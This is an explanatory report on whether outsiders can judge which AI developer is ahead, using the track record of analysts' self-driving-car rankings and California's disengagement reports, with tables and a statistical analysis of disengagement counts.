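# Can outsiders reliably tell which AI developer is actually ahead?

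## What would it mean for a developer to be ahead?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies and laboratories that build AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Journalists, analysts and politicians often say that one of them, or one country, is "ahead". Investors act on these claims when they choose which company to fund, governments when they decide what to restrict or subsidise, and developers when they decide how fast to move.

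Most people who make or use such claims are outsiders, who judge a developer without access to its internal systems or data. They infer what a developer can do from signals, which are publicly visible facts such as a test score, a permit or a funding round. Some people doubt that this can work at all. In 2020 the firm Navigant Research marked Tesla down in its yearly ranking of automated-driving companies for inconsistent product performance and for promising too much about a future taxi network, as Duffy reported for the news site Tech Brew. The website CleanTechnica called the ranking "nonsense" and argued that nobody can assess a company's proprietary technology from the outside. The same objection applies to AI models, but testing it requires a definition of "ahead".

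### Three meanings of "ahead"

A developer may be ahead because it sells the best product today. It may have built the strongest system, whether or not it has released it. Or it may have the best chance of winning later because of its money, partners or rate of progress. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and a different company can lead in each sense at the same time.

In 2023, for example, Ford had the best product for someone buying a car that could steer and control its own speed on the highway, according to Consumer Reports' *Ford's BlueCruise Remains CR's Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System*. The magazine put 17 such systems through 40 tests each and gave Ford's 84 points, General Motors' 75 and Tesla's 61. Ford had also come first in an earlier round of 12 systems, according to Hall's *Ford's BlueCruise automated driving system tops Consumer Reports study*,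 published that January. But drivers using any of these systems still had to watch the road.

Guidehouse Insights, which had taken over Navigant's ranking, listed four companies that were running commercial pilots of driverless taxis: Google's sister company Waymo, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, and the Chinese firms Baidu and AutoX. Yet its analysts ranked Mobileye first, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology that had yet to start driverless operations but was expected to do so that year. The choice makes sense because the ranking was a judgement about prospects. Guidehouse Insights' *Mobileye, Waymo, Baidu, and Cruise Named Leading Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Vendors* describes the list as an assessment of the companies "best equipped to be the leaders".

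So Ford, Mobileye and one of the four driverless operators could each claim to be ahead in 2023. Even within one meaning of "ahead", the answer depends on what the judge counts. Consumer Reports gave weight to how well a system keeps the driver's attention on the road, where Ford scored 9 out of 10 and Tesla 3. On capabilities and performance alone, Mercedes-Benz came first with 10, and Tesla tied with Ford at 9. If "ahead" means having the strongest system, a driverless pilot shows that a car can drive itself in one place, but not which of the four such cars is best. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) names Cruise as the first American leader because it was the first to run a regular service in the downtown of a major city, San Francisco, through an app that anyone could download. That is a reasonable criterion, but it measures service more than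 engineering.

### Who is driving: assistance and driverless operation

The systems that Consumer Reports tested and the cars that Waymo runs differ in kind. The usual terms for the difference come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at level 2 on one stretch of road and level 0 on the next.

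Two of the levels matter most here. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time while a person supervises. That person is the driver in every sense. A chart that SAE (2021) drew up to explain the levels puts it bluntly: "You are driving", even with your feet off the pedals. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot belong here. At level 4, high automation, the car does all the driving and never requires a person to take over, but only within limits that its developer sets. The chart's example is a local driverless taxi, which may have no steering wheel or pedals. (Level 3 lies between them: the car drives, but a person must take over when it asks.)

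A self-driving feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as certain neighbourhoods, certain speeds or good weather. A company can make driverless operation much easier by choosing a small and simple domain. Level 5 automation has no such limits. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote in 2020 that no developer had credibly promised level 5 anytime soon.

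Much confusion comes from cars that are still being developed toward level 4, which developers normally test with a safety driver inside who can take over the driving. Smith (2020), in *How Reporters Can Evaluate Automated Driving Announcements*, separates the "aspirational" level, which the developer hopes to reach, from the "functional" level, at which the car currently operates. A shuttle designed to need no driver, but which still carries an attentive safety driver, has an aspirational level of 4 and a functional level of 2. SAE's definitions go by design intent, so the company can correctly call its shuttle level 4 in a press release. In Smith's view, a car that needs an attentive safety driver isn't yet an automated vehicle, and a company that keeps one aboard is, for the most part, not yet confident in its system. This holds even when the safety driver never touches the wheel during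 a trip.

A robotaxi, finally, is a car that carries paying passengers and drives itself.

### What "ahead" means for an AI model

Claims that OpenAI or DeepSeek is ahead are mostly about large models that work with text, images and computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The program predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make later ones more accurate. After this stage, called pretraining, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings and on tasks whose results a computer can check.

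All of this happens inside the company. A model is released when people outside the company can use it, and release takes two main forms. The developer can keep the weights and sell access, so that users send requests to the developer's computers and get back only the answers. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify. An internal model is one the developer has built and may use itself but has not released.

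People compare models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers or bugs in real software that the model has to fix. Outsiders can run a benchmark on any model they can access, but for internal models they usually depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

A developer could be ahead in three senses. First, it could have the best product on sale, meaning the released model that serves customers best. Outsiders can at least try the candidates. Second, it could have built the strongest system, which may well be an internal model and so much harder to judge from outside. The developer can also use an internal model in its own research, so it may benefit from a hidden lead while customers see nothing. Third, it could have the best chance of winning later, which depends on things like computing power, money and staff,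 and on what "winning" means.

### Why self-driving cars are a usable test case

Nobody can yet check most claims about who will win in frontier AI, but many such claims about self-driving cars can be checked, because people published forecasts and rankings for years and we can now compare them with the results. Smith observes that automated vehicles were predicted to be 20 years away from the late 1930s until the early 2010s, and about five years away ever since. By the late 2010s, well over 100 companies were working on them. In 2024, between 30 and 40 remained, according to Guidehouse Research's *Guidehouse Insights Leaderboard Report*. Argo AI, which Ford had funded, was among those that had closed.

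The surviving companies are easy to identify. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's public driverless service reached 14 cities in September 2026. In California alone, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to state Public Utilities Commission data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). So outsiders can now compare what people believed about Waymo and its rivals with what the companies went on to do.

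The comparison between self-driving cars and AI models has limits, though. Leadership in self-driving should be easier to judge, because a car either needs a person in it or doesn't, whereas a frontier model has no such threshold to cross. A driverless car also has to appear on public roads, while an internal model can stay in a data centre. If outsiders judged self-driving badly, that is a reason to doubt they can judge AI well. But anyone can test a released AI model for very little money, and few outsiders in 2017 could get into a self-driving prototype, let alone test a dozen side by side. How well outsiders judged the car industry is therefore evidence about AI, but fairly weak evidence where the two differ on access.

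### A yardstick for the driving claims

Scoring old claims about self-driving requires an outcome that everybody can see. A suitable one is whether the developer, or its direct successor, went on to carry paying members of the public with nobody at the wheel or monitoring from inside the car.

The question requires paying members of the public, which excludes staged demonstrations and rides for employees. Smith likewise says that a service part of the public can regularly use matters far more than a one-off demonstration. The words "monitoring from inside" exclude a car whose safety driver has moved to the passenger seat. The successor clause covers projects that change their name or owner, as Google's self-driving project did when it became Waymo in 2016.

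A developer can meet the yardstick and still fail later. Cruise met it in San Francisco, but General Motors suspended the service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit, and disbanded the operation in December 2024. Someone who said early in 2023 that Cruise had one of the strongest systems had a good case, but was wrong if they meant that Cruise would win.

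One fair objection to the yardstick is that taking the safety driver out may show boldness more than skill. Smith compares it to climbing without ropes, which shows more about the climber's confidence than their ability. Running a paid public service over a long period partly answers this objection, since a reckless operator is likely to have crashes that others notice, as Cruise did.

A more serious objection concerns people outside the car. Remote help ranges from a control room watching a whole fleet to a person steering a single car, and companies have often been vague about where they fall in that range. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and stationary Waymo cars blocked busy intersections. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a human check first, and that these requests had piled up.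 Brooks argues that how often people have to intervene matters most, because it determines whether the business can make money. He may be right, but outsiders can see whether somebody is sitting in a car and mostly can't see into the control room. The yardstick therefore allows remote help, which costs it some accuracy.

Even this yardstick can be awkward to apply. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, but it had safety drivers aboard and so did not meet the yardstick. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. Two weeks later, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (Condon, 2026) cited figures from the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker, which counted more than 200 Tesla cars without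 safety drivers in six cities and more than 4,000 Waymo cars in 14. If those Teslas take fares from the public, Tesla meets the yardstick too, though years after Waymo and with about a twentieth of the cars. The yardstick can establish which company met it first, but it does not measure fleet size.

### False positives, false negatives and lead time

Once we fix the outcome that defines being ahead, we can count a signal's mistakes. A false positive marks a developer as ahead when it is not, and a false negative fails to identify a developer that is ahead. Suppose a ranking puts four of ten developers in its top group, and three of the ten later reach the outcome, two of them from the top group. The ranking then has two false positives and one false negative. Half of its top group was ahead, compared with the three in ten expected from picking at random, though that improvement may be too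 small to justify a major business decision.

A signal's lead time is how long it appears before the outcome. If a developer gets a permit in March 2018 and carries its first paying passenger without a safety driver in March 2020, the permit had a lead time of two years. A driverless taxi picking up passengers in the street is a nearly perfect signal, but it has no lead time, so it is useless to an investor who wanted to know beforehand.

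Economists have worked on the same problem with currency crises. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed watching a set of economic indicators and treating any that crossed a threshold as a warning of a crisis within 24 months. They chose thresholds that balanced the risk of false alarms against the risk of missing crises. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, rebuilt and extended the system. It showed Asian economies as vulnerable some months before their crisis began in July 1997, but it also frequently missed crises or predicted ones that never came. Edison concluded that it was useful for diagnosis but no substitute for ordinary scrutiny of each country.

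Edison's study also shows how much rests on the definition of the outcome. She computed an index of pressure on each currency:

pressure = % change in exchange rate − α × % change in foreign reserves

α is a weight that makes the two parts equally volatile, and the exchange rate is the price of foreign currency, so a falling currency raises the index. A crisis was any period in which the index rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. Kaminsky and colleagues had used 3, and the lower threshold produced more crises from the same history. Similarly, if success in self-driving required a thousand cars or a profit, some developers that now count as successes would become failures, and some correct signals would become false positives.

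The time window matters just as much. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service. If Tesla's driverless fleet lasts and grows, his judgement will look like a false negative. An investor's judgement in 2016 that Tesla was ahead was a false positive over a five-year window, but over ten or eleven years it may pass as a correct call with a very long lead time. Brooks deals with this problem in his own forecasts by fixing the years in advance. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars and other technologies, many in the form "no earlier than" or "by" a stated year, and he has scored them in public every January since.

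## How did analysts' rankings of self-driving companies turn out?

Navigant Research, a market research firm, published its first "leaderboard" of self-driving companies in October 2015. The consultancy Guidehouse later acquired Navigant and continued the series, which reached its ninth edition at the end of 2025. The full report cost $3,800 in 2017 and costs $3,950 now, so most people saw only the ranking, usually under a headline about who was winning.

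### How the analysts scored companies

From 2017 to 2020 the analysts scored each company on ten criteria: its vision, partners, production plans, plans for reaching the market, sales and distribution, technology, product capability, product quality, product range, and "staying power", which is roughly whether the company can afford to carry on. Each criterion counted towards either a strategy score or an execution score, according to Hagstrom's *US racing ahead in driverless cars, new report finds* (2018), and the two scores decided the company's tier. Creative Collaboration's *Waymo ranked top, Tesla ranked last, in latest Guidehouse leaderboard* (2021) gives the cut-offs: leaders had 75 or more on both strategy and execution, contenders 50 to 75, challengers more than 25, and followers less. The analysts could override the cut-offs, and in 2021 they made Tesla a follower although it had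 scored 34.7.

Only one of the ten criteria is technology itself, though product capability and product quality overlap with it. Alex Roy, a motoring journalist, complained in The Drive's *Who Is Really #1 In Self-Driving Cars?* that all ten carried equal weight. If the total was a plain average, a zero for technology would have lowered a company's score by at most 10 points out of 100. Ford scored 85 in 2017 and Waymo 73.4, so Ford would have stayed ahead of Waymo even with that zero.

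The editions before and after those years used different methods. In 2015 Navigant ranked only carmakers, on 12 criteria that included pricing and geographic reach. MH&L's *Who's Leading the Race in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2015) noted that the ranking left out Google, which was already testing self-driving cars on public roads. From 2021 Guidehouse ranked the companies that built the driving systems instead of those that would put cars on the road. In the 2021 edition it also replaced the criteria of product capability and product quality with "commercial readiness" and "R&D progress".

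### Nine editions and their leaders

GoAuto reported the 2015 ranking, and Business Insider reported the 2017 scores. The later leaders come from the firm's own announcements and contents pages, published under the name Navigant Research in 2018 and Guidehouse Research by 2025. The table's fourth column uses the measure from the previous section, which is paid public rides with no driver or monitor aboard.

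| Edition | Companies | Leaders, in order | Leaders that met the yardstick by December 2026 | Tesla's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 18 | Daimler, Audi, BMW, GM | 1 of 4 | 12th or 13th (accounts differ) |
| April 2017 | 18 | Ford, GM, Renault-Nissan, Daimler | 1 of 4 | 12th |
| January 2018 | 19 | GM, Waymo, Daimler-Bosch, Ford, Volkswagen, BMW-Intel-FCA, Aptiv, Renault-Nissan | 3 of 8 | 19th |
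| 2019 | 20 | Waymo, GM Cruise, Ford | 2 of 3 | 19th |
| March 2020 | 18 | Waymo, Ford, Cruise, Baidu | 3 of 4 | 18th |
| April 2021 | 15 | Waymo, Nvidia, Argo AI, Baidu | 2 of 4 | 15th |
| Early 2023 | 16 | Mobileye, Waymo, Baidu, Cruise | 3 of 4 | 16th |
| 2024 | 20 | Waymo, Baidu | 2 of 2 | 20th |
| End of 2025 | 15 | Waymo, Baidu, Nvidia, Mobileye | 2 of 4 | 10th |

The rankings in the first two editions turned out badly. Of the companies ranked as leaders in either edition, only General Motors (GM) ever carried paying passengers in driverless cars, through its subsidiary Cruise, and it has since abandoned the effort.

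Navigant's rankings from 2018 to 2020 were much more accurate. In 2019 it gave Waymo 86.7 points and GM 86.6, according to Transport Topics' *Detroit at Center of Autonomous Tech Universe, Navigant Report Shows*. Navigant noted that no company was yet running a commercial service without a safety driver. Both companies later did, so Navigant was right about them well in advance.

The later editions deserve less credit than the table suggests. By April 2021 Waymo was already carrying members of the public in Chandler, Arizona, with no safety driver, as Golson pointed out in *Forget Tesla*, and by early 2023 Cruise and Baidu had driverless services too, so naming them as leaders took no foresight. (The measure is a little unfair to the chip maker Nvidia, which sells hardware and software to other developers and runs no taxis.) When the 2021 edition came out, Sam Abuelsamid, the analyst behind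 most of the series, predicted that struggling companies would shut down or sell themselves to those "in the upper half of this list". Argo AI, third in that edition, closed the next year.

Individual companies' rankings changed a lot. Ford went from sixth in 2015 to first in 2017 and fourth nine months later. Renault was 16th and Nissan 10th in 2015, and 18 months later their alliance was third. Mobileye climbed six places between 2021 and 2023 to come first. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles, was 11th of 16 in 2023, 19th of 20 in 2024 and sixth of 15 in 2025. According to Zoia, Navigant explained Ford's fall in 2018 by saying that GM and others had advanced quickly while Ford's plans remained solid. That may be true, since the industry was changing fast. But a ranking that can change this much in nine months is of little use to a company choosing a partner for the next ten years.

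The full rankings changed less than the top places did. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.80 for the 16 companies in both the 2023 and 2024 editions. It was only 0.50 for the 12 carmakers in both the 2015 and 2017 editions, with merged groups given their better 2015 place.

Tesla came last or next to last in every edition from 2018 to 2024. Abuelsamid gave Design News (2018) reasons that anyone could check: Tesla refused to use lidar (sensors that measure distance with lasers), had no backup computer and had no way of keeping its sensors clean. In 2021 Guidehouse added that Tesla had overpromised for nearly five years. At the end of 2025, Guidehouse moved Tesla up to contender, tenth in the list. By June 2026 Tesla had fully driverless robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas, according to Axios' *Robotaxi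 rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), which is enough to meet the yardstick used here.

The analysts were right for a long time that Tesla wasn't close, but they were much less right about the companies they ranked above it. Of the 18 names above Tesla in the January 2018 list, which Teslarati's *Tesla placed dead last in self-driving race by Navigant* reproduced in full, only five have since carried paying passengers without a driver.

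### The 2017 top ten, nine years on

The April 2017 edition is the fairest to score in detail because it was the first to include technology companies, nobody yet had a driverless service, and enough time has passed to check its rankings. The table shows the promises that Business Insider listed at the time.

| Rank and score | Company | What it promised in 2017 | Position in December 2026 | Met the yardstick? |
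|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (85.0) | Ford | Driverless ride-hailing fleet in 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed | No |
| 2 (84.8) | GM | Self-driving Chevrolet Bolt, no date | Closed Cruise in December 2024 | Yes, then stopped |
| 3 (82.0) | Renault-Nissan | Full autonomy in 2020 | Nissan still developing a robotaxi | No |
| 4 (77.7) | Daimler | Driverless trucks in 2020 | No driverless taxi service | No |
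| 5 (75.9) | Volkswagen | Self-driving Audis in 2020 | Still developing a robotaxi | No |
| 6 (75.2) | BMW | Driverless car in 2021 | No driverless taxi service | No |
| 7 (73.4) | Waymo | No confirmed date | Driverless service in 14 cities | Yes |
| 8 (73.4) | Volvo | Large trials, no launch date | Turned to Waymo for its system | No |
| 9 (70.7) | Delphi | Cars in public hands in 2022 | Successor venture, Motional, driverless in Las Vegas | Yes, through Motional |
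| 10 (66.4) | Hyundai | No full autonomy until 2030 | Majority owner of Motional | Yes, through Motional |

Four of the ten passed, but that count is generous because Delphi and Hyundai both passed through the same new service, Motional. Delphi, a car-parts supplier, renamed itself Aptiv and formed Motional as a joint venture with Hyundai in 2020. Motional began carrying paying riders without a safety driver on 2 December 2026, with only a handful of cars, as Dnistran reported in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. A week earlier, only two of the ten would have passed. Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, expects to close the gap with the leaders in two years, according to Nam (2026) in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*.

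Four of the top ten companies met the yardstick, but so did two or three of the bottom eight. Baidu, which Navigant put last with 47.1 points, has run driverless taxis for years, and Tesla, ranked 12th, now has some. The Boston startup nuTonomy, ranked 17th, arguably counts too, because Delphi bought it later in 2017 and its work went into Motional. Ten companies picked at random from the list would have included three or four that met the yardstick on average, so the ranking was barely better than chance. The top six did worse than chance. Only GM passed, and none of the six runs a driverless taxi today.

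One reason appears in Business Insider's summary of the case for each company. The case for Renault-Nissan, ranked third, included ProPILOT, which controls steering and speed on highways, and the case for Daimler, ranked fourth, included the semi-autonomous features in Mercedes-Benz cars. The analysts took these driver-assistance products as evidence of progress towards driverless cars, but for at least these two companies the products were not evidence of that.

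The companies' promised dates didn't predict which of them would reach full autonomy either. Hyundai was the most cautious of the ten, refusing to commit to it before 2030, and is one of the few that have achieved it.

### What a ranking by driverless operation would have given

If the analysts had replaced their ten criteria with a list of companies that carried paying passengers without a driver, the list would have been empty in 2017, 2018 and 2019. If they had also counted driverless tests, Waymo would have been alone at the top by January 2018. The Drive reported that Waymo was already testing with no driver aboard, while GM, which Navigant ranked above it, was promising a launch in 2019.

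In April 2021, the simple rule's list would have had one serious entry, Waymo, while Guidehouse named four leaders. In early 2023, the list would have had Waymo, Cruise, Baidu and AutoX. Guidehouse's leaders that year were the same except that they included Mobileye, which it ranked first, instead of AutoX, which it ranked 12th, according to the contents page from Guidehouse Insights. Neither Mobileye nor AutoX looks like a good choice now. Mobileye wasn't among the top five robotaxi companies in the 2026 index that Axios reported, and AutoX dropped off Guidehouse's list after 2024. The simple rule also included Cruise less than a year before its service stopped.

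In June 2026 the advisory firm Autnmy AI ranked robotaxi companies by a method close to this rule. It used public information to score them on six factors, with 70% of the weight on driverless operations, scale and revenue. According to Axios, the top five were Waymo, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai, WeRide and Tesla. Waymo, Baidu and the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide dominated commercial robotaxi services in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles*. Yet Guidehouse's list from the end of that year leaves out both Pony.ai and WeRide, and its 2024 list ranked Pony.ai 18th of 20.

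The driverless rule is far more accurate than the analysts' rankings about which company is ahead now. But it would have been no use to an investor in 2017 who wanted a forecast, which is what the analysts were trying to sell.

### Were the analysts ranking something else?

Weeks after the 2017 edition, Abuelsamid answered critics by writing that the leaderboard had always been meant to gauge who was best positioned to commercialise automated driving, not who had the best technology. Good technology was "necessary but not sufficient", he wrote, because companies also needed factories, distribution and support, or partners who had them. He told Design News that without the ability to get vehicles on the road "the best software in the world won't help". In *Most Developed Automated Vehicle Tech Doesn't Equate to a Best Solution Today* (Abuelsamid, 2018), he explained that Tesla scored well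 on vision but lagged on much of the rest.

Navigant was ranking companies mainly on commercialisation rather than software, so the complaint that it misjudged Ford's software fails. But the ranking still turned out badly, because carrying paying passengers without a driver is a fair test of commercialisation. Enough time has also passed to judge it, since Abuelsamid expected automated mobility to become a commercial reality in the early 2020s. The 2019 edition is easier to defend because it assessed readiness to launch over the next decade, according to Seredynski (2019), in *Scorecard*, and Volkswagen or Nissan may still launch in that time.

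The analysts seem to have mistaken manufacturing for the scarce ingredient, assuming that a technology company would struggle to get cars built. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, argued in Robohub's *No, Detroit is not winning the robocar race* (2017) that a couple of dozen companies already made cars well and that somebody would gladly accept an order for 100,000 of them. Within weeks, Waymo had ordered another 500 minivans from Fiat Chrysler. Abuelsamid noted the order and wrote that a firm manufacturing commitment could make Waymo a leader. Waymo came second in the next edition of the rankings.

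The business criteria did have some value, because staying power mattered. Nearly every American company that reached driverless service had a rich parent (Alphabet for Waymo, GM for Cruise, Amazon for Zoox). Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that Motional nearly disappeared in 2024 and survived as a company majority-owned by Hyundai. But Ford and GM also had the money to continue, and both stopped. Outside analysts could see from a strong balance sheet that a company was able to keep going, but they couldn't see whether its board would want to.

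### Could anyone have done better from a distance?

The harshest critics said ranking the companies was impossible. In CleanTechnica's *Navigant's Nonsense About Tesla Autonomous Driving* (2020), Maarten Vinkhuyzen argued that analysts have no hard data because research projects happen behind closed doors. He thought the honest entry for most companies on most criteria was either "unknown" or "does not matter". He also admitted that his own article had the same problem.

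The events of April 2017 count against this view, at least for first place. Templeton hadn't bought the report and had no more access to the companies' data than Navigant did, but he wrote that the carmakers were behind Waymo "by a fair distance". Roy asked which company was closest to a level 4 car, even one limited to a small area, and said that he would bet on Waymo and that it was hard to find anyone who disputed its advantage. Both were right, and both reached their answer by asking who was closest to driving without a person. Navigant had the same public facts but combined them with nine other criteria, which obscured them.

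The critics were no better than the analysts at judging the companies below first place. Templeton thought GM belonged on the list only for its partnership with the ride-hailing company Lyft, but GM's Cruise became one of the first to follow Waymo into driverless service. Roy considered Tesla level with Waymo in the race that mattered. Teslarati predicted in 2018 that Waymo and Cruise would probably take far longer than Tesla to reach large scale, but by August 2026 Waymo had about 20 times as many driverless cars as Tesla. Outsiders could identify one clear leader but mostly couldn't tell the order of the companies behind it.

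Ashlee Vance, who wrote a biography of Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, suggested that Navigant's client list, which included Ford, had skewed the 2017 result. Roy rejected this and defended Abuelsamid's credibility. Nothing public settles the matter, but the equal weights are enough to explain Ford's score, and Navigant dropped Ford to fourth in the next edition, which makes favoritism seem less likely.

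### Did rival rankings agree?

In early 2023 another research firm, ABI Research (2023), published its first ranking of self-driving "platforms", the packages of chips, software and sensors that suppliers sell to carmakers. It ranked eight companies, with Mobileye first, followed by Nvidia, Qualcomm, the French parts supplier Valeo, and Waymo. Waymo placed behind Valeo, whose complete systems offered only advanced driver assistance, even though Waymo scored 10 out of 10 for the maturity of its platform and had just driven a million miles on public roads without a driver.

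Guidehouse also ranked Mobileye first that winter. According to Mobileye (2023), it was the only company on both firms' lists of four leaders, and both credited its long record in driver assistance. The firms agreed because they valued the same existing business, so the second ranking added little evidence about who would run driverless cars. None of ABI's top four has its own robotaxi service among the five leading ones in the 2026 index.

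Other outsiders reached the opposite conclusion from Navigant's early editions. *Silicon Valley is winning the race to build the first driverless cars*, from the Swiss business school IMD, compared GM, Ford and Volkswagen with Tesla, Uber and Waymo and favoured the technology companies. That was right about Waymo, but Uber sold its self-driving unit to the developer Aurora in 2020.

### How companies and newspapers used the results

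Companies liked to publicise rankings in which they did well. On the day of the 2017 announcement, Ford's chief technology officer, Raj Nair, wrote that he was proud of his team's work "to lead the self-driving revolution" and honoured by the recognition (Rhodan, 2017, *Ford Pulls Ahead of Uber and Waymo*). In 2023 Mobileye, which had no driverless service at the time, announced that two research groups had recognised it as the leader in developing autonomous vehicle technology. Johnson noted in *Tesla FSD* that Mobileye had paid to promote the news on Twitter.

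Nvidia's website displayed a chart, attributed to Navigant, that ranked Nvidia first and Tesla last, according to 42HOW's *Elon responds to Navigant Research's autonomous driving ranking where Tesla ranked last*. Musk replied that the order should be reversed. Nvidia did not come first overall in any of the nine editions above.

In each case, the qualification was missing from public accounts. Abuelsamid's judgement about who was best positioned to commercialise became a claim about whose technology was best. Roy cites a 2017 *Wired* headline about Detroit "stomping" Silicon Valley. In January 2018, Hagstrom's article in *China Daily* treated a ranking of companies as a ranking of countries, reporting that the US was ahead because Waymo, GM and Ford made up almost half of the eight leaders. Baidu was 14th in that edition but second in the June 2026 index, with two more Chinese companies right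 behind it.

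## What did California's disengagement reports show about who was ahead?

Navigant's analysts relied on plans and partnerships partly because companies kept their test results private, except in California. From 2014 to 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how many disengagements they had, meaning times when a car's self-driving mode switched off. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology that the American public could see.

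### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement in a car with a safety driver as either a technology failure that turned off the self-driving mode or a situation in which safe operation required the driver to take over at once. In a car without a driver, it meant switching the system off to protect the passengers, the public or the vehicle. Taking the wheel at the end of a shift did not have to be reported.

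Each report covered 1 December to 30 November and was due on 1 January. The company listed the miles each car drove itself each month. For each disengagement, it gave the type of road, who or what triggered it, and a description of the cause in language a non-technical person could follow.

Companies had to report only tests of systems at SAE level 3 or above on California's public roads. They did not have to report simulation, private-track tests, tests in other states or driver-assistance products. So Tesla, whose product was level 2, could report 12.2 miles for all of 2019, which it said came from a single trip around its headquarters.

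Companies counted their own disengagements. The DMV punished those that failed to file reports, and in February 2020 it revoked the permits of two, Roadstar.AI and Xmotors.AI. Crowe (2021) wrote in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* that the accuracy of the counts was "always a question".

### From filings to a league table

The DMV warned every year that the reports were not meant for comparing companies. Journalists compared them anyway, by a simple division:

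miles per disengagement = miles driven in self-driving mode ÷ disengagements

The table below shows which company had the highest figure each year. The figures come from Fortune (2017) for 2015 and 2016; Bigelow (2018), *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, for 2017; The Robot Report (2020), *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*, for 2018 and 2019; Crowe for 2020; Choi (2022), *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*, for 2021; and The Robot Report (2024), *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023*, for 2023.

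| Reporting year | Highest figure | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements | Waymo's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Waymo (then Google) | about 1,250 | 341 | same |
| 2016 | Waymo | about 5,100 | 124 | same |
| 2017 | Waymo | 5,596 | 63 | same |
| 2018 | Waymo | 11,017 | about 115 | same |
| 2019 | Baidu | 18,050 | 6 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | Waymo | 29,945 | 21 | same |
| 2021 | AutoX | about 50,100 | 1 | about 8,000 |
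| 2022 | Cruise | about 96,000 | 9 | about 17,000 |
| 2023 | Zoox | 177,602 | 4 | 17,311 |

Waymo came first every year through 2018, and Cruise followed at some distance in 2017 and 2018. Over the next five years, five different companies came first, four of them with fewer than ten disengagements each.

### How much of the order was luck?

In 2019 Baidu drove four cars 108,300 miles in California and reported six disengagements, according to TechNode's *Baidu tops California's new self-driving report* (2020). Some Chinese outlets quickly celebrated a win over Waymo, as South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?* recounts. But with the same cars and software, Baidu could easily have had four disengagements or nine.

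Statisticians usually handle rare events like these with the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count varies by chance when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If a company reports k disengagements, the 95% interval for the average number to expect over the same miles runs between these limits:

lower = ½ × χ²(0.025, 2k)
upper = ½ × χ²(0.975, 2k + 2)

Here χ²(p, d) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom falls with probability p. For k = 6 the limits are 2.20 and 13.06. Dividing Baidu's 108,300 miles by each of them gives an interval from about 8,300 to 49,200 miles per disengagement. The same calculation for some of its rivals in 2019 gives:

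| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | 8,300 to 49,200 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 | 11,000 to 16,100 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 | 9,600 to 15,700 |
| AutoX | 32,054 | 3 | 10,685 | 3,700 to 51,800 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 6,476 | 4,500 to 9,800 |
| Nuro | 68,762 | 34 | 2,022 | 1,400 to 2,900 |

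Waymo's whole interval lies inside Baidu's. If Baidu's cars had disengaged at Waymo's rate, we would expect about 8.2 disengagements over those miles, with a 29% chance of six or fewer. So we can't tell from the data which of the top four was best. They do show Pony.ai behind Waymo and Cruise, and Nuro behind all five. The intervals are probably too narrow, because disengagements come in clusters, for example when a bad software release goes out or roadworks appear on a regular route.

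The evidence for AutoX's first place for 2021 is even weaker. It rested on one disengagement in 50,100 miles, which gives an interval of about 9,000 to 2 million miles per disengagement. Choi reported that James Jeffs, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, pointed out that a second disengagement would have halved AutoX's figure. A company with Cruise's 2021 rate of one disengagement per 41,700 miles would have had at most one over AutoX's mileage about two times in three.

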